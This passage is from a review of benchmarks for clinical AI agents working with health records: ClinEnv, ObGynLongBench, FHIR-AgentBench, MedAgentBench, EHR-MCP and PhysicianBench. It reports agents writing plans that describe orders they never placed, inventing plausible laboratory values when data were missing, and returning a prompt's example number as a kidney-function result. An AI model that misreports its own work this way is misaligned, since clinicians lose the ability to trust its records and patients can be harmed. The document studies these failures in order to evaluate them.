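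Learning importance from clinicians' habits has a more basic weakness. In the invented heparin case, suppose the hospital team had also missed the reaction to the drug. They would leave the falling platelet count out of their account of the stay, so the sentence that reported it would get a 0. The model would then learn from this case that such counts do not matter. A detector trained this way is least likely to flag the facts that clinicians tend to overlook, which are the ones where a second check would be most useful. AgentEHR has a similar problem because it uses recorded care as its answer key.

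### Why a judge model misses what is absent

A simpler check is to give a language model the source and the summary and ask whether anything is wrong. Fox and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 pairs of notes to test this. They listed the facts in each consultation's transcript and corrected the reference note until it was complete or nearly complete. They then made a copy with a single error, which is a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in the other 202.

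They tested eight versions of a judge model, which differed in whether the prompt asked only about accuracy or also about completeness, whether the judge gave a yes/no answer or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The first measure was how often the judge rated the flawed note below the correct version, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.50. The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

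Fox and colleagues explain the gap by noting that a false statement in a note gives the model a sentence to check against the transcript, while an omission does not. To find an omission, the model would have to go through the transcript, decide which facts matter and look for each one in the note. A general question such as "is anything missing?" does not make it do this.

Physicians may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, whether these were omissions or false statements. Biro and colleagues expect, but did not test, that clinicians also find omissions harder to catch, because they have to remember what the patient said instead of recognising a mistake on the page.

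### Listing the facts first

Detection improved when the researchers broke the task into smaller checks. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the severity of the rest.
3. A model looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is there.
4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

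The last rule matters because the list has about 38 facts. If the software averaged the results instead, one missing allergy would lower the score by less than three percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. In a comparison on a smaller test set, at the same false alarm rate, averaging found 8% of the omissions and the rule found 21%.

A single prompt with instructions to list the facts and then check them also worked, but only when the model could reason at length before answering. It costs about $0.05 per note, compared with $0.45 for the pipeline, but it returns only a score, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact.

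The table shows the percentage of notes that each method flagged. The benchmark columns use the pairs with planted errors. The other columns use 261 notes from the three commercial scribes, and 87 of these notes had a confirmed omission.

| Method | Benchmark, with omission | Benchmark, complete | Real scribe notes, with omission | Real scribe notes, no confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge that gives a score | 8.3 | 6.5 | 29.9 | 9.8 |
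| Best judge that answers yes or no | 42.3 | 32.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6 | 2.7 | 51.7 | 22.4 |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 36.9 | 6.2 | 85.1 | 44.2 |

Even the better methods miss most omissions on the benchmark. They do best when a clinically important fact is missing from the entire note. If the fact is missing from one section but stated in another, the pipeline never flags the omission and the single prompt rarely does. This is a smaller problem for an agent, which reads the whole summary, than for a doctor who looks only at the allergy section.

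Both methods raised far more false alarms on the real notes, which lack many minor facts, than on the benchmark notes, which each lack only one. Some of the alarms counted as false may be correct, because the strict review rejected many genuine errors. When the pipeline flagged a note with a confirmed omission, it named that omission in 34 of 45 cases.

After the researchers adjusted its threshold on the real notes, the single prompt flagged 32% of those with an omission and 5% of those without a confirmed error. If 15% of notes have an omission, as in the scribe audit, a hospital that checked 1,000 notes would get about 94 flags, of which about 50 would be correct, and would miss another 104 notes with omissions.

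These results need independent confirmation. Fox and colleagues work at Composo, a company that runs its own judge model, and one of them did most of the clinical checking. There are also no outside labels to compare the planted omissions with. However, Composo's judge did poorly on omissions too, a result the researchers had no commercial reason to report.

### Summaries for a clinician and summaries for an agent

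A clinician who reads a summary can open the chart, and Kahl and colleagues recommend that hospitals make this easy. A doctor who was at the consultation may also remember what the note leaves out. An agent working from a forward-only summary has no memory of the missing information to prompt it to query the record again, so the same omission is probably more dangerous when an agent relies on the summary.

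The clinical studies show that models omit important facts even when they have the whole source, so a larger context window will not prevent omissions once an agent starts to summarise. Draper and colleagues also found that each scribe wrote notes of similar length whether the consultation lasted five minutes or eleven. If a summariser does the same with an agent's growing history, it will have to leave out more each time.

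A fact that is lost early also tends to stay lost. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations with interpreter errors. What the interpreter left out was also missing from one scribe's notes in six of nine cases and from the other's in seven of nine. Each scribe's notes included only one of the four statements the interpreter added. The numbers are very small, but the pattern makes sense, because the scribe doesn't receive the missing words from the interpreter. Similarly, a forward-only summariser working from an earlier summary doesn't receive what that summary left out.

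The judge experiments suggest that an agent should not rely on asking itself whether its summary is complete. It could list the important facts in its history and check the summary for each one before the software deletes anything. But the list would include only what seemed important at that moment, so it could miss the platelet count in the heparin case, just as Slipstream's check could. OmitEHR is also limited because one of its inputs is the time left until discharge, which nobody knows while the patient is still in hospital.

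The clinical studies cannot show how often an agent's summaries omit important facts, because they tested different kinds of summary. A scribe condenses a conversation of a few minutes, and a hospital-course summary covers a stay that is already over. An agent has to summarise thousands of lines of query results before it knows the diagnosis, and may do so many times in one run. It also needs information that a clinician's summary can often leave out, such as which searches found nothing.

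These studies also do not show how often a missing fact changes a decision. Researchers could measure this by stopping an agent just after it writes a summary, as in CompAct-Bench, and having clinicians identify the important facts it left out. The agent would then continue twice from the same point, once with those facts restored and once without. Comparing the final diagnoses or orders over enough runs to rule out chance would show how much harm the omissions do.

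## ClinEnv and other tests of decisions over a long course of care

Researchers have to record both what an agent found and what it decided if they want to know whether it fails because it lacks facts or because it misjudges them. ClinEnv, which Lu and colleagues released in June 2026, records both for whole hospital stays. They conclude that the main limit is clinical reasoning, but their data support this less firmly than they suggest. A benchmark of pregnancy records gives a better idea of how much missing facts and poor judgment each contribute.

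### A hospital stay in stages

ClinEnv consists of 3,509 admissions of 1,809 patients from MIMIC-IV. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads each discharge note, lists the decisions that the doctors made, and finds where each one falls in the timeline. Each of these points ends a stage. The software skips orders that only continue a drug, and copies the correct answers from the structured tables. In the final stage, the agent must give the discharge diagnoses. Cases have 2.65 stages on average, and half have at least three.

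The model must question four sources before it decides. GPT-5.4-mini plays all of them, and in each role it sees only part of the record:

- The patient describes symptoms and past illnesses in lay language.
- The nurse reports vital signs, fluids and the drugs given.
- The laboratory returns results for the tests that the model names, if the hospital ran them.
- The history source supplies discharge summaries from earlier admissions.

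The model can take up to 60 turns per stage. Answers from earlier stages stay in its context, and the software adds the hospital team's actual decisions, so the model's mistakes do not carry over.

The simulated sources can be wrong, however. In one published run, a woman had chest pain and anaemia, and the correct first decision was to examine her stomach with an endoscope. At the next stage, GPT-5.4 asked the patient and the nurse whether she had had an endoscopy. The patient did not think so, and the nurse found no record of one. The software is designed to report the procedure to the model before this point, so either the model overlooked the report or the software failed to send it. The model also requested iron studies again, although the laboratory had reported one stage earlier that there were none.

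### How partial credit works

A drug decision first has to have the right action, which is to start, stop, switch or adjust. If the action is wrong, the score is zero. If it is right, the exact drug scores 1. For any other drug, the software compares the two codes in the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification, which run from the body system to the individual substance. The score depends on how many characters the codes share from the left:

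| Shared characters | What the drugs have in common | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Chemical subgroup | 0.8 |
| 4 | Pharmacological class | 0.6 |
| 3 | Therapeutic group | 0.3 |
| 1 | Body system | 0.1 |

In the anaemia case, the model started ferrous sulfate (B03AA07) and the hospital had started ferrous gluconate (B03AA03). The first five characters of the codes match, so the answer scores 0.8. This seems fair, since both are iron tablets.

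The rule is stricter in other cases. The hospital later gave the same woman tramadol for rib pain. Oxycodone, another opioid, would have scored 0.6 and acetaminophen 0.3. Ibuprofen would have scored 0 because its code is in the group for muscle and joint drugs, while tramadol's is in the group for nervous system drugs.

For diagnoses and procedures, a language model first translates the answer into an ICD code. The software then compares this code and all the broader categories above it (the set *A*) with the same set for the correct code (*A*\*):

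score = 2 × |*A* ∩ *A*\*| / (|*A*| + |*A*\*|)

If each set has four members and they share two, the score is 2 × 2 / 8 = 0.5. A wrong diagnosis from the right area of medicine can therefore get half credit.

The software also tells the model how many decisions of each type to submit, and hides the types that are not needed. In the anaemia case, the model was told that it needed one procedure in the first stage and one drug in the second. Models therefore do not lose points for the length of their lists, as they do in AgentEHR, but they also never have to decide whether the patient needs treatment at all, so ClinEnv cannot detect an agent that operates unnecessarily or fails to act.

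### Diagnosis and management

Lu and colleagues tested seven models. The table shows F1 for all stages combined, for diagnosis stages, and for management stages, which cover decisions about drugs and procedures. Information coverage is the share of relevant facts that the model's questions revealed.

| Model | All stages | Diagnosis | Management | Information coverage | Turns per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
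| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 8.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 8.8 |

Every model scored about three times as high on diagnosis as on management. Drugs were the hardest part. GPT-5.4 scored 0.38 on procedures but only 0.10 on drugs, and no other model scored noticeably higher on drugs.

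Wrong actions and wrong drugs both contributed heavily to the low drug scores. Lu and colleagues attribute the scores to the choice of drug, because the models chose the right action for 53 to 73% of the drug decisions. But 79% of the recorded drug decisions were to start a drug, so a model that always answered "start" would have chosen the right action more often than any of them. GPT-5.4 lost 44% of the possible points by choosing the wrong action. When its action was right, its drugs scored only about 0.17 on average (0.097 / 0.56), so most of them were at best distantly related to what the hospital gave.

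Models are probably better at diagnosis than at management, but by less than the scores suggest. A wrong action scores zero, and no equivalent rule applies to diagnoses. The model also makes diagnoses at the end of the stay, which is an advantage they have in AgentEHR too, and by then it has information on which treatments the team chose.

As in AgentEHR, some drugs counted as wrong may be reasonable. In another published stage, a patient with a pancreatic cyst was in severe pain and could not eat. The model's choice differed from the recorded one: one was to start hydromorphone, a strong painkiller, and the other was to start intravenous fluids. The model scored zero, although such a patient may well need both.

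A gap between diagnosing correctly and taking the right steps also appears when clinicians write the answer key. For *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 35 clinicians wrote 333 consultations with simulated patients and specified the correct diagnosis, the questions a model must ask and the steps it must take, such as ordering a test. Claude Opus 5 got 90.7% of the diagnoses right but took all the required steps in only 44.1% of the cases. It met every requirement in 29.4% of the cases, the highest share among the 31 models.

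The standard is strict because half of the cases require at least five steps. A model that completed each step 85% of the time would complete all five in 44% of cases (0.85⁵). Still, the results suggest that newer models have improved more in diagnosis than in carrying out an assessment. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, diagnostic accuracy rose from 80.2% to 87.4%, while the share of cases with all required steps fell from 53.2% to 39.3%. The rate of full success hardly changed, going from 23.4% to 24.3%.

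### Lost information or weak reasoning

GPT-5.4's management decisions in ClinEnv got much worse during a stay, with F1 falling from 0.21 at the first management stage to less than 0.03 by the fourth. The number of queries rose from about four to more than fifty over the stages, while coverage stayed near 0.45. The correlation between coverage and F1 across all stages was only 0.08.

Lu and colleagues infer that the model is limited by its ability to reason about a long and complicated case, not by its access to information. It retrieves the same share of facts late in the stay as it does earlier, and its decisions are no better in stages where it retrieves more.

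This argument has several weaknesses. A constant coverage of 0.45 means that more than half of the relevant facts never came up, and the number of missing facts grows with the record. If a patient has 40 relevant facts at the first stage and 80 at the fourth, the model misses 22 at the first and 44 at the fourth. The average also hides differences between sources. GPT-5.4 obtained 89% of the nurse's facts but only 25% of the laboratory's, and many drug decisions depend on laboratory results.

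Coverage also gives every fact the same weight. A judge model lists the key facts in each source, about 33 on average, and checks which of them appeared in the answers. In the invented heparin case, an agent could obtain nearly all of these facts and still miss the falling platelet count. The low correlation with F1 may therefore mean only that the number of facts an agent obtains is a poor guide to whether it has the decisive one. Across the seven models, the correlation was 0.87, but with so few models this could just mean that stronger models are better at both tasks.

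The most important objection is that coverage counts the facts that the sources returned, but the model may no longer use all of those facts when it decides. At a late stage, the context contains the conversations from all earlier stages, so a laboratory value from the first stage may still be there without affecting the answer. Lu and colleagues describe no summarisation step that could remove the value, but their result does not rule out that the model fails to use it.

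The growing number of queries fits this explanation. Lu and colleagues describe most of the late queries as redundant, and an agent that has lost track of information it already has would probably query for it again. Agents in AgentEHR also got stuck repeating queries.

But the scoring may encourage some of this repetition, or at least make it hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues' coverage measure compares only the answers from the current stage with the record since admission. Information from the nurse at the first stage would therefore earn a model no credit at the fourth, even if the model had retained it, unless it requested the information again.

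Their measure of query efficiency has a similar problem. In the main text, it is coverage divided by the number of queries per source, with no penalty if that number is one or less. With four sources and a coverage of 0.45, four queries give an efficiency of 0.45 and 52 queries give 0.035. But according to the appendix, the software multiplies coverage by *N* / (*N* + *K*), where *N* is the number of key facts and *K* the number of queries. With about 100 facts, efficiency would then fall only from 0.43 to 0.30. The late queries look wasteful under both formulas, but much less so under the second.

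The drop in F1 may have causes other than case length. Only patients with complicated stays reach a fourth management stage, and the late decisions may be less predictable. More than fifty queries is also close to the limit of 60 turns, so some runs may have ended before the model submitted an answer. Lu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

ClinEnv also has a direct mode, in which the model receives all the events up to the decision without having to ask for them. Results from this mode could help settle the dispute, but Lu and colleagues report none. If the model's decisions improved greatly, access to information would be a major problem after all. If they stayed poor, the cause would have to be reasoning, the answer key or trouble reading a long record.

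Fang and colleagues gave models either a complete intake form or a patient to question, and the effect on diagnostic accuracy depended on the model. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 12.9 percentage points higher in conversation, where it could also order tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 63.9% with the form to 29.4% in conversation. Gathering information was clearly a serious limit for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although managing the conversation may have caused some of the errors.

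### The same decision with more of the record

*ObGynLongBench*, the benchmark that takes its answers from guidelines, is a cleaner test because it repeats the same question and changes only how much of the record the model sees. It has 1,500 multiple-choice questions about 976 pregnancies at a Chinese hospital. One topic is cholestasis of pregnancy, a liver disorder in which the right decision depends on itching, bile acid levels, liver enzymes and the week of pregnancy.

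Each model answers every question under three conditions. It receives only the facts needed for the answer, all records from the same day, or the full history up to that point, which averages 30,800 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the 17 models.

| Model | Needed facts only | Same-day records | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | 67.1 | 68.7 |
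| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.8 | 61.2 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.4 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.3 | 58.4 | 61.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 64.0 | 48.1 | 41.3 |

All 17 models were 7.6 to 22.7 percentage points less accurate with the full history than with only the needed facts. The full history contains those same facts, so accuracy falls when a model has to find them in a longer record.

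The results also show roughly how much each problem contributes. Gemini 3 Flash got 31.3% of the questions wrong with the full history and 20.9% wrong with only the needed facts. About two thirds of its errors would therefore have remained even if it had found everything, while the other third came from having to work with the whole record. For the other three commercial models in the table, the share caused by working with the whole record was between 36 and 40%. On this benchmark, weak reasoning or knowledge caused more errors than lost information did.

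Errors in the answer key can explain only a small part of this. Three resident physicians checked 100 of the questions and, by majority vote, judged 96 answers correct, one wrong and three uncertain. The estimate is still rough, because a model can guess correctly among the answer options in any condition. It also comes from small or fast models, so the shares may differ for the strongest ones.

A model given only the needed facts also benefits from someone having already picked out what matters. The gap between its performance and that of a model given the full record therefore reflects both the length of the record and the difficulty of recognising relevant facts. Researchers could separate the two by adding increasing amounts of irrelevant records to the same case while keeping the needed facts in place.

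Comparisons between shorter and longer records do not do this. Accuracy on ObGynLongBench fell steadily from the shortest to the longest records, but the longest records mostly come from decisions late in pregnancy, which may be harder. All 17 models did worse on patients' later decision points than on the first, by an average of 5.4 percentage points.

A language model also judged how well the answers used the needed facts. Its ratings fell as the records grew longer, and three other judge models gave broadly similar ratings on a sample of 100 answers. The judge saw only the answering models' written explanations, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. But the falling ratings are what one would expect if the models fail to use facts that are in their context, a failure that ClinEnv's coverage measure cannot detect.

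*ClinTraceBench* (Wang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) provides more evidence on the effect of the surrounding text. The researchers turned the records of 385 MIMIC-IV patients into artificial doctor-patient dialogues spanning several visits, and asked four models 6,271 questions about them. Accuracy was 13 to 14 percentage points lower for the longest quarter of the dialogues than for the shortest quarter, but the researchers acknowledge that the patients with long records were also sicker.

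Two of their other comparisons keep the evidence constant. When the models had to find a laboratory value, they were right 78 to 84% of the time with the full dialogue and 89 to 92% with a compact table of the same visits. Other questions were about facts missing from the record, so the correct reply was that there was insufficient information. The models gave that reply in 88 to 99% of cases when they saw only the last visit, but in 70 to 91% when they saw everything. In many of the wrong answers, they invented a plausible value. A longer record may give a model more material to invent an answer from, but a model that sees only one visit also has more reason to decline any question.

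### What condensed records lose

Because ObGynLongBench keeps the question fixed, it can also compare ways of reading the same record. It tested three Qwen3.5 models with a forward-only summary that the model updated with each new week of records. Accuracy was 57.9% with the summary and 59.6% with the full history. The loss was larger for decisions that depend on findings from earlier visits, where accuracy fell from 56.4% to 51.7%. Accuracy rose by about one point for decisions that depend on a single visible fact. These results, from real patient records, fit the argument against forward-only summaries.

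The summaries also used twice as many tokens as reading the record directly, although a 31,000-token record fits easily into these models' context windows.

An agent that read the question first and then searched the record scored highest, with 64.2% overall and 62.1% on the decisions that depend on earlier findings. These models had scored about 15.5 percentage points lower when they read the record directly than when they were given the needed facts, and searching closed about 30% of that gap. The agent started with a precise question and a list of possible answers, which make it easier to know what to search for, but an agent that has to propose the day's orders has neither.

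Wang and colleagues tested what is lost when a record is condensed. In some dialogues, they added a statement by the doctor linking a finding to a diagnosis, and a model then wrote a summary of about 500 tokens. When asked whether the doctor had made the link, the four models using the summary recognised none of the 19 links. Two memory systems, which store extracted facts or short notes and retrieve them when needed, preserved at most one. The condensed records usually kept the laboratory result but lost the statement connecting it to the diagnosis.

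The sample is very small, and 500 tokens is a severe limit for several hospital visits. But the finding suggests that checking a summary for missing facts may not be enough. In the heparin case, a summary could pass that check and still omit a doctor's note that the platelet count and the clot might be connected.

Even with the full dialogues, the models were right only 26 to 47% of the time when asked whether a laboratory value had risen, fallen or stayed stable over several visits, and by how much. They found individual values much more reliably, so most of these errors probably came from combining the values.

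*LongMedBench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests fact-finding, reasoning about time, and clinical decisions on records that cover many admissions. It uses 335 patients from MIMIC-IV, with an average of almost 20 hospital stays per patient and 45 events per stay. The models used explicit dates well but had trouble inferring when events happened. Search and memory systems improved the retrieval of facts, but decisions still depended heavily on what was in the immediate context.

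ObGynLongBench had a similar result. Adding months of earlier records to the same-day records raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. Giving the model the needed facts directly raised its accuracy by another 10.4 points, so the full history contained useful information that the model failed to use. Still, the current visit may sometimes contain most of what a decision requires.

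## From single queries to whole consultations: MedAgentBench, FHIR-AgentBench and PhysicianBench

The benchmarks described so far end with an answer in text. To handle a whole consultation, an agent must also find data through the standard interface of the hospital's record system, place orders and write a note. Researchers first tested these operations one at a time, and recent models get about nine in ten of the simplest ones right. Liu and colleagues then combined the operations into whole consultations in PhysicianBench, and the best model completed fewer than half.

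### Single operations

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) contains 300 short tasks based on the records of 100 Stanford patients. In half of the tasks the agent must find information, such as a patient's latest magnesium level, and in the other half it must take an action, such as recording a blood pressure or ordering a test. The agent has at most eight rounds, and in each one it can read from the record, submit a new entry or finish.

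In one type of task, the agent checks a patient's potassium and orders a replacement if the level is too low. The instructions supply the drug's code and the dosing rule, which is 10 milliequivalents for every 0.1 below the threshold. If the level is 3.1 and the threshold is 3.5, the agent should order 40 milliequivalents. The agent has to look up a number, apply a rule and fill in a form correctly, but the physician who wrote the task has already made the clinical decision.

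When MedAgentBench came out in January 2025, the best of 12 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 69.7% of the tasks. It got 85.3% of the information tasks right but only 54.0% of the actions. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on actions (71.3%) than on information tasks (52.7%), so skill at finding data and skill at placing orders may not go together.

Scores are now much higher. *Cura 1T* (2026), written by the developers of a medical model, reports 89.4% for GPT-5.5, 93.7% for the best general model in its comparison and 94.0% for the developers' own model. *Medmarks* (2026) cites a follow-up to MedAgentBench in which GPT-4.1, a much older model, scored 91.0%, and 98.0% with an added memory. The test conditions may differ, but GPT-4.1 would be unlikely to match GPT-5.5 unless the software around the model strongly affected scores on tasks this short.

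In *Cura 1T*, the untrained model's main failure was choosing the correct action but writing the order incorrectly. It often left out a required field, used a wrong code or entered details that did not match the request.

MedAgentBench never writes an agent's orders to the record, so even a perfect score would not prove that the agent can place orders in a live system. Jiang and colleagues designed it this way to avoid resetting the server after every task, since the server takes about 90 seconds to start. Their software only checks that an order is in a readable format and reports success to the agent. Afterwards, a set of rules checks the text of the order.

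### Having the data and misreading it

An agent can answer a question about a record wrongly because it never found the data or because it misread them. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) scores these two steps separately. It uses 2,931 questions that originally came from clinicians, each about one patient in MIMIC-IV, and lists the FHIR resources needed to answer each one. Precision and recall here refer to the resources the agent retrieved.

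The records are far too long to read in full. They average about 9,000 resources per patient, or 3 million tokens, but 80% of the questions need at most two resources. The table shows results for OpenAI's o4-mini with a tool that fetches all of a patient's resources of one type.

| Agent | Precision | Recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieval, model reads the results | 0.41 | 0.58 | 22% |
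| One retrieval, model writes code to analyse them | 0.41 | 0.58 | 33% |
| Repeated retrieval, model reads the results | 0.33 | 0.71 | 20% |
| Repeated retrieval, model writes code | 0.35 | 0.68 | 50% |

Repeated retrieval found more of the data but did not improve the answers by itself. When the agent could also write code, correct answers rose from 20% to 50%, although recall was slightly lower. Without code, the agent must therefore have gotten many answers wrong after finding the data it needed.

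Lee and colleagues attribute this mainly to the nested structure of FHIR data, which is hard for models to interpret without code. The amount of data probably matters as much. Each resource takes about 330 tokens, so the 32,000-token context window could hold only about 100. Without code, the agent with repeated retrieval correctly answered 97% of the questions about diagnoses but fewer than 1% of those about observations such as laboratory values and vital signs, even though it had retrieved 61% of the observations it needed. Records contain far more observations than diagnoses, and code can filter them without the model reading each one.

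Using code also introduced errors. With a single retrieval, it lowered the share of correct answers about hospital visits from 88% to 55%. Agents often counted every visit instead of only inpatient stays, and some of their code failed to run.

Some of the published failures are search errors. One agent was asked how often staff had recorded a patient's output from an ostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen. It searched the procedures and answered 0, but the hospital stores these measurements as observations, and the correct answer was 68. Another agent searched for a respiratory rate under the international code, while the hospital used its own, and reported no measurement for that day.

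In a third case, the agent was asked how often doctors had prescribed famotidine, a drug that reduces stomach acid, during the patient's last stay. The agent retrieved all 77 drug orders, but its code looked for the drug's name in only one field of each order. The orders in this record do not use that field and point to a separate resource that contains the name. The code therefore found no match, and the agent answered 0 when the correct number was 1.

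In all three cases, a technical mistake produced an answer that looks like a clinical finding. A clinician who reads "no such observation" cannot tell whether the measurement is missing or the agent used the wrong code. This mistake may not lower the score either, because the correct answer to about 24% of the questions is an empty result, and an agent whose search fails can get these right by luck.

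*PatientFlowSynth* (2026) found signs of this effect. Guidance raised agents' strict success rate but made them worse at recognising when a chart had insufficient evidence. The researchers conclude that failed retrieval can mask errors of interpretation. An agent can't misread records it never finds, so better search can expose mistakes that were previously hidden.

The models that Lee and colleagues tested are from 2025 or earlier, and newer systems do better on related tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026), the best trained agent answered 77% of its questions correctly, which the researchers still call "well below the bar for autonomous clinical use". In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed all six tasks made up of specific questions about patient records, but only four of the eight in which it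 had to find errors in the data without being told what to look for. There were few tasks, and each was attempted only once, but preparing a treatment plan is closer to the second kind of task.

### Retrieval in a working hospital

*EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) connected GPT-4.1 to the data of Keio University Hospital in Tokyo through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools. The study covered eight patients who had received the antibiotic vancomycin for a bloodstream infection. The agent performed six tasks for the hospital's infection control team. The researchers ran each prompt ten times and compared the agent's answers with those physicians had extracted by hand.

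The agent always chose the right tools. It made no mistakes in retrieving body weight, current antibiotics or the species of bacteria found in blood cultures, but it failed on the white blood cell count in five of ten runs for one patient. In a published example, it requested almost four months of results, exceeded the tool's limit of 1,000 records and returned an error message.

Another failure was harder to notice. The agent had to calculate creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function that doctors use to set the dose of vancomycin. It requested laboratory results for a single day, when the patient had only a urine test, and answered 21.5, a number the prompt had given as an example of the correct format. In a successful run on the same patient, it extended the search by one day, found the creatinine value and calculated 113.6 mL/min. A value as low as 21.5 suggests severe kidney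 disease, and a doctor who trusted it might have given far too little vancomycin.

The hardest task was counting the days of vancomycin treatment after the blood cultures became negative. For some patients, the agent was wrong in all ten runs, so comparing answers across runs would not reliably catch such errors.

These results are much better than those on FHIR-AgentBench, probably because the tools ran database queries that the researchers had written in advance. The agent only had to supply a patient number and, for most tools, a range of dates. This removes many opportunities for error, but the agent can retrieve only what the developers anticipated.

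The study is also too small to show that the simple tasks are safe. A task with no errors in eight patients could still fail for up to about 31% of patients (at 95% confidence), and repeated runs on the same patients do not lower that limit. Masayoshi and colleagues worked with past cases, so nobody used the answers to treat a patient.

### How PhysicianBench tests a consultation

Liu and colleagues released PhysicianBench in May 2026. Its 100 tasks come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care physician sends a question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and replies in writing. The tasks cover 21 specialties and take about 27 tool calls on average. Eleven physicians, most of them internists, checked that each task was clear, safe and faithful to the specialist's original answer.

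The agent has nine tools for searching the record, one for writing files, and four for creating drug orders, other orders (such as tests and referrals), appointments, and messages. It can take up to 100 turns. Its software keeps the entire interaction history without summarising it, but cuts any tool result after 10,000 characters and suggests a narrower search. The agent can therefore miss a fact that it never requested or that was cut from a result.

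The records come from real patients, but to protect privacy the researchers altered them more heavily than MIMIC's creators altered theirs. They shifted laboratory values slightly, removed some diagnoses and drugs at random, and added plausible ones unrelated to the task. A language model rewrote the notes. The physicians checked that the facts needed for the solution still matched the record, but some remaining contradictions may come from these changes and not from the original hospital records.

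Each task has several checkpoints, with 670 across all tasks. Software checks the agent's orders by querying the server for new entries with the right drug, dose and frequency. For results such as a risk score, the software calculates the correct value from the record, and a language model extracts the value from the agent's note. A language model also grades clinical reasoning and documentation against written criteria. The agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint.

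### One task from query to order and note

In one published run, Claude Opus 4.6 acts as an endocrinologist for a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, meaning her body makes too little of the hormone cortisol. She takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day to replace it but reports fatigue, unstable blood pressure, a fast heartbeat and poor appetite. The agent has to decide whether the dose is sufficient and write a management plan.

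The plan depends on the cause. In primary adrenal insufficiency, the adrenal glands themselves are damaged and usually also make too little aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt and blood pressure. Patients then need a second drug, fludrocortisone, to replace it. In the secondary form, the glands lack the signal from the pituitary gland to make cortisol, but they still make aldosterone. The run went as follows:

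1. The agent requested the patient's diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results and vital signs. The coded diagnosis was "adrenal insufficiency, unspecified".
2. It searched for more specific codes and found none.
3. It opened the recent notes. A telephone note described "known secondary adrenal insufficiency" and attributed it to steroid eye drops and opioids. The agent called this note very informative.
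4. It wrote a plan that described the condition as primary. The plan raised the hydrocortisone to 20 mg a day and added fludrocortisone.
5. It saved the plan and stopped after 44 tool calls.

The agent contradicted the decisive fact, which was in its context. Its main evidence for the primary form was a high level of renin, an enzyme that rises when aldosterone is low. But the laboratory results also showed an aldosterone level of 37.0 ng/dL, which is hard to reconcile with glands that cannot make the hormone. The patient was also taking valsartan, a blood pressure drug that can raise renin. The agent included neither fact in the evidence listed in its plan. Fludrocortisone could have made things worse for her, as her blood pressure had reached 164/86.

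Liu and colleagues list six checkpoints for this task on the project's website:

| The agent must | Type | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause, current dose and recent results | Retrieval | Software and language model | Failed |
| Assess the current dose and identify the form of the disease | Reasoning | Language model | Probably failed |
| Propose a new dose | Reasoning | Language model | Probably passed |
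| Order a cardiology referral | Action | Software | Failed |
| Plan for the case that symptoms persist | Reasoning | Language model | Probably passed |
| Write a complete and safe plan | Documentation | Language model | Failed |

The run passed two of the six checkpoints. Liu and colleagues report that it had failures of all four types, so both passes must have been among the three reasoning checkpoints. The word "probably" marks the most likely assignment of the passes, since the new dose and the contingency plan depend little on the form of the disease.

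### The gap between a written plan and a placed order

The most common action failure for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 was what Liu and colleagues call an output gap, in which the agent writes the right action in its note but never creates the order. MedAgentBench can hardly detect this because most of its action tasks involve little more than creating the order. In a consultation, the agent also writes a long plan, which it may treat as the finished work.

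The missing cardiology referral in the adrenal case is a doubtful example. Liu and colleagues say the plan included an urgent referral, but the passage they print recommends one only if blood pressure remains poorly controlled after four to six weeks, and the agent's closing summary also makes it conditional. An agent that has decided to wait should not place the order yet. If the specialist was right that the patient needed the referral now, the agent misjudged the urgency rather than forgetting the order.

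Unclear instructions may explain other cases. In the published version of this task, the agent must develop a plan that includes referrals and save it to a file. According to the general instructions, the agent can place orders, but a reader could reasonably conclude that the clinician wanted only the plan. Many hospitals might prefer an agent that leaves the ordering to a person.

The gap becomes dangerous when a note records an action as done when it wasn't. The next doctor reads that the patient has started a statin and has no reason to check the prescriptions. The note also contradicts the tables, a kind of disagreement that Kwon and colleagues counted in MIMIC-III, and a later agent may have to work out which is right.

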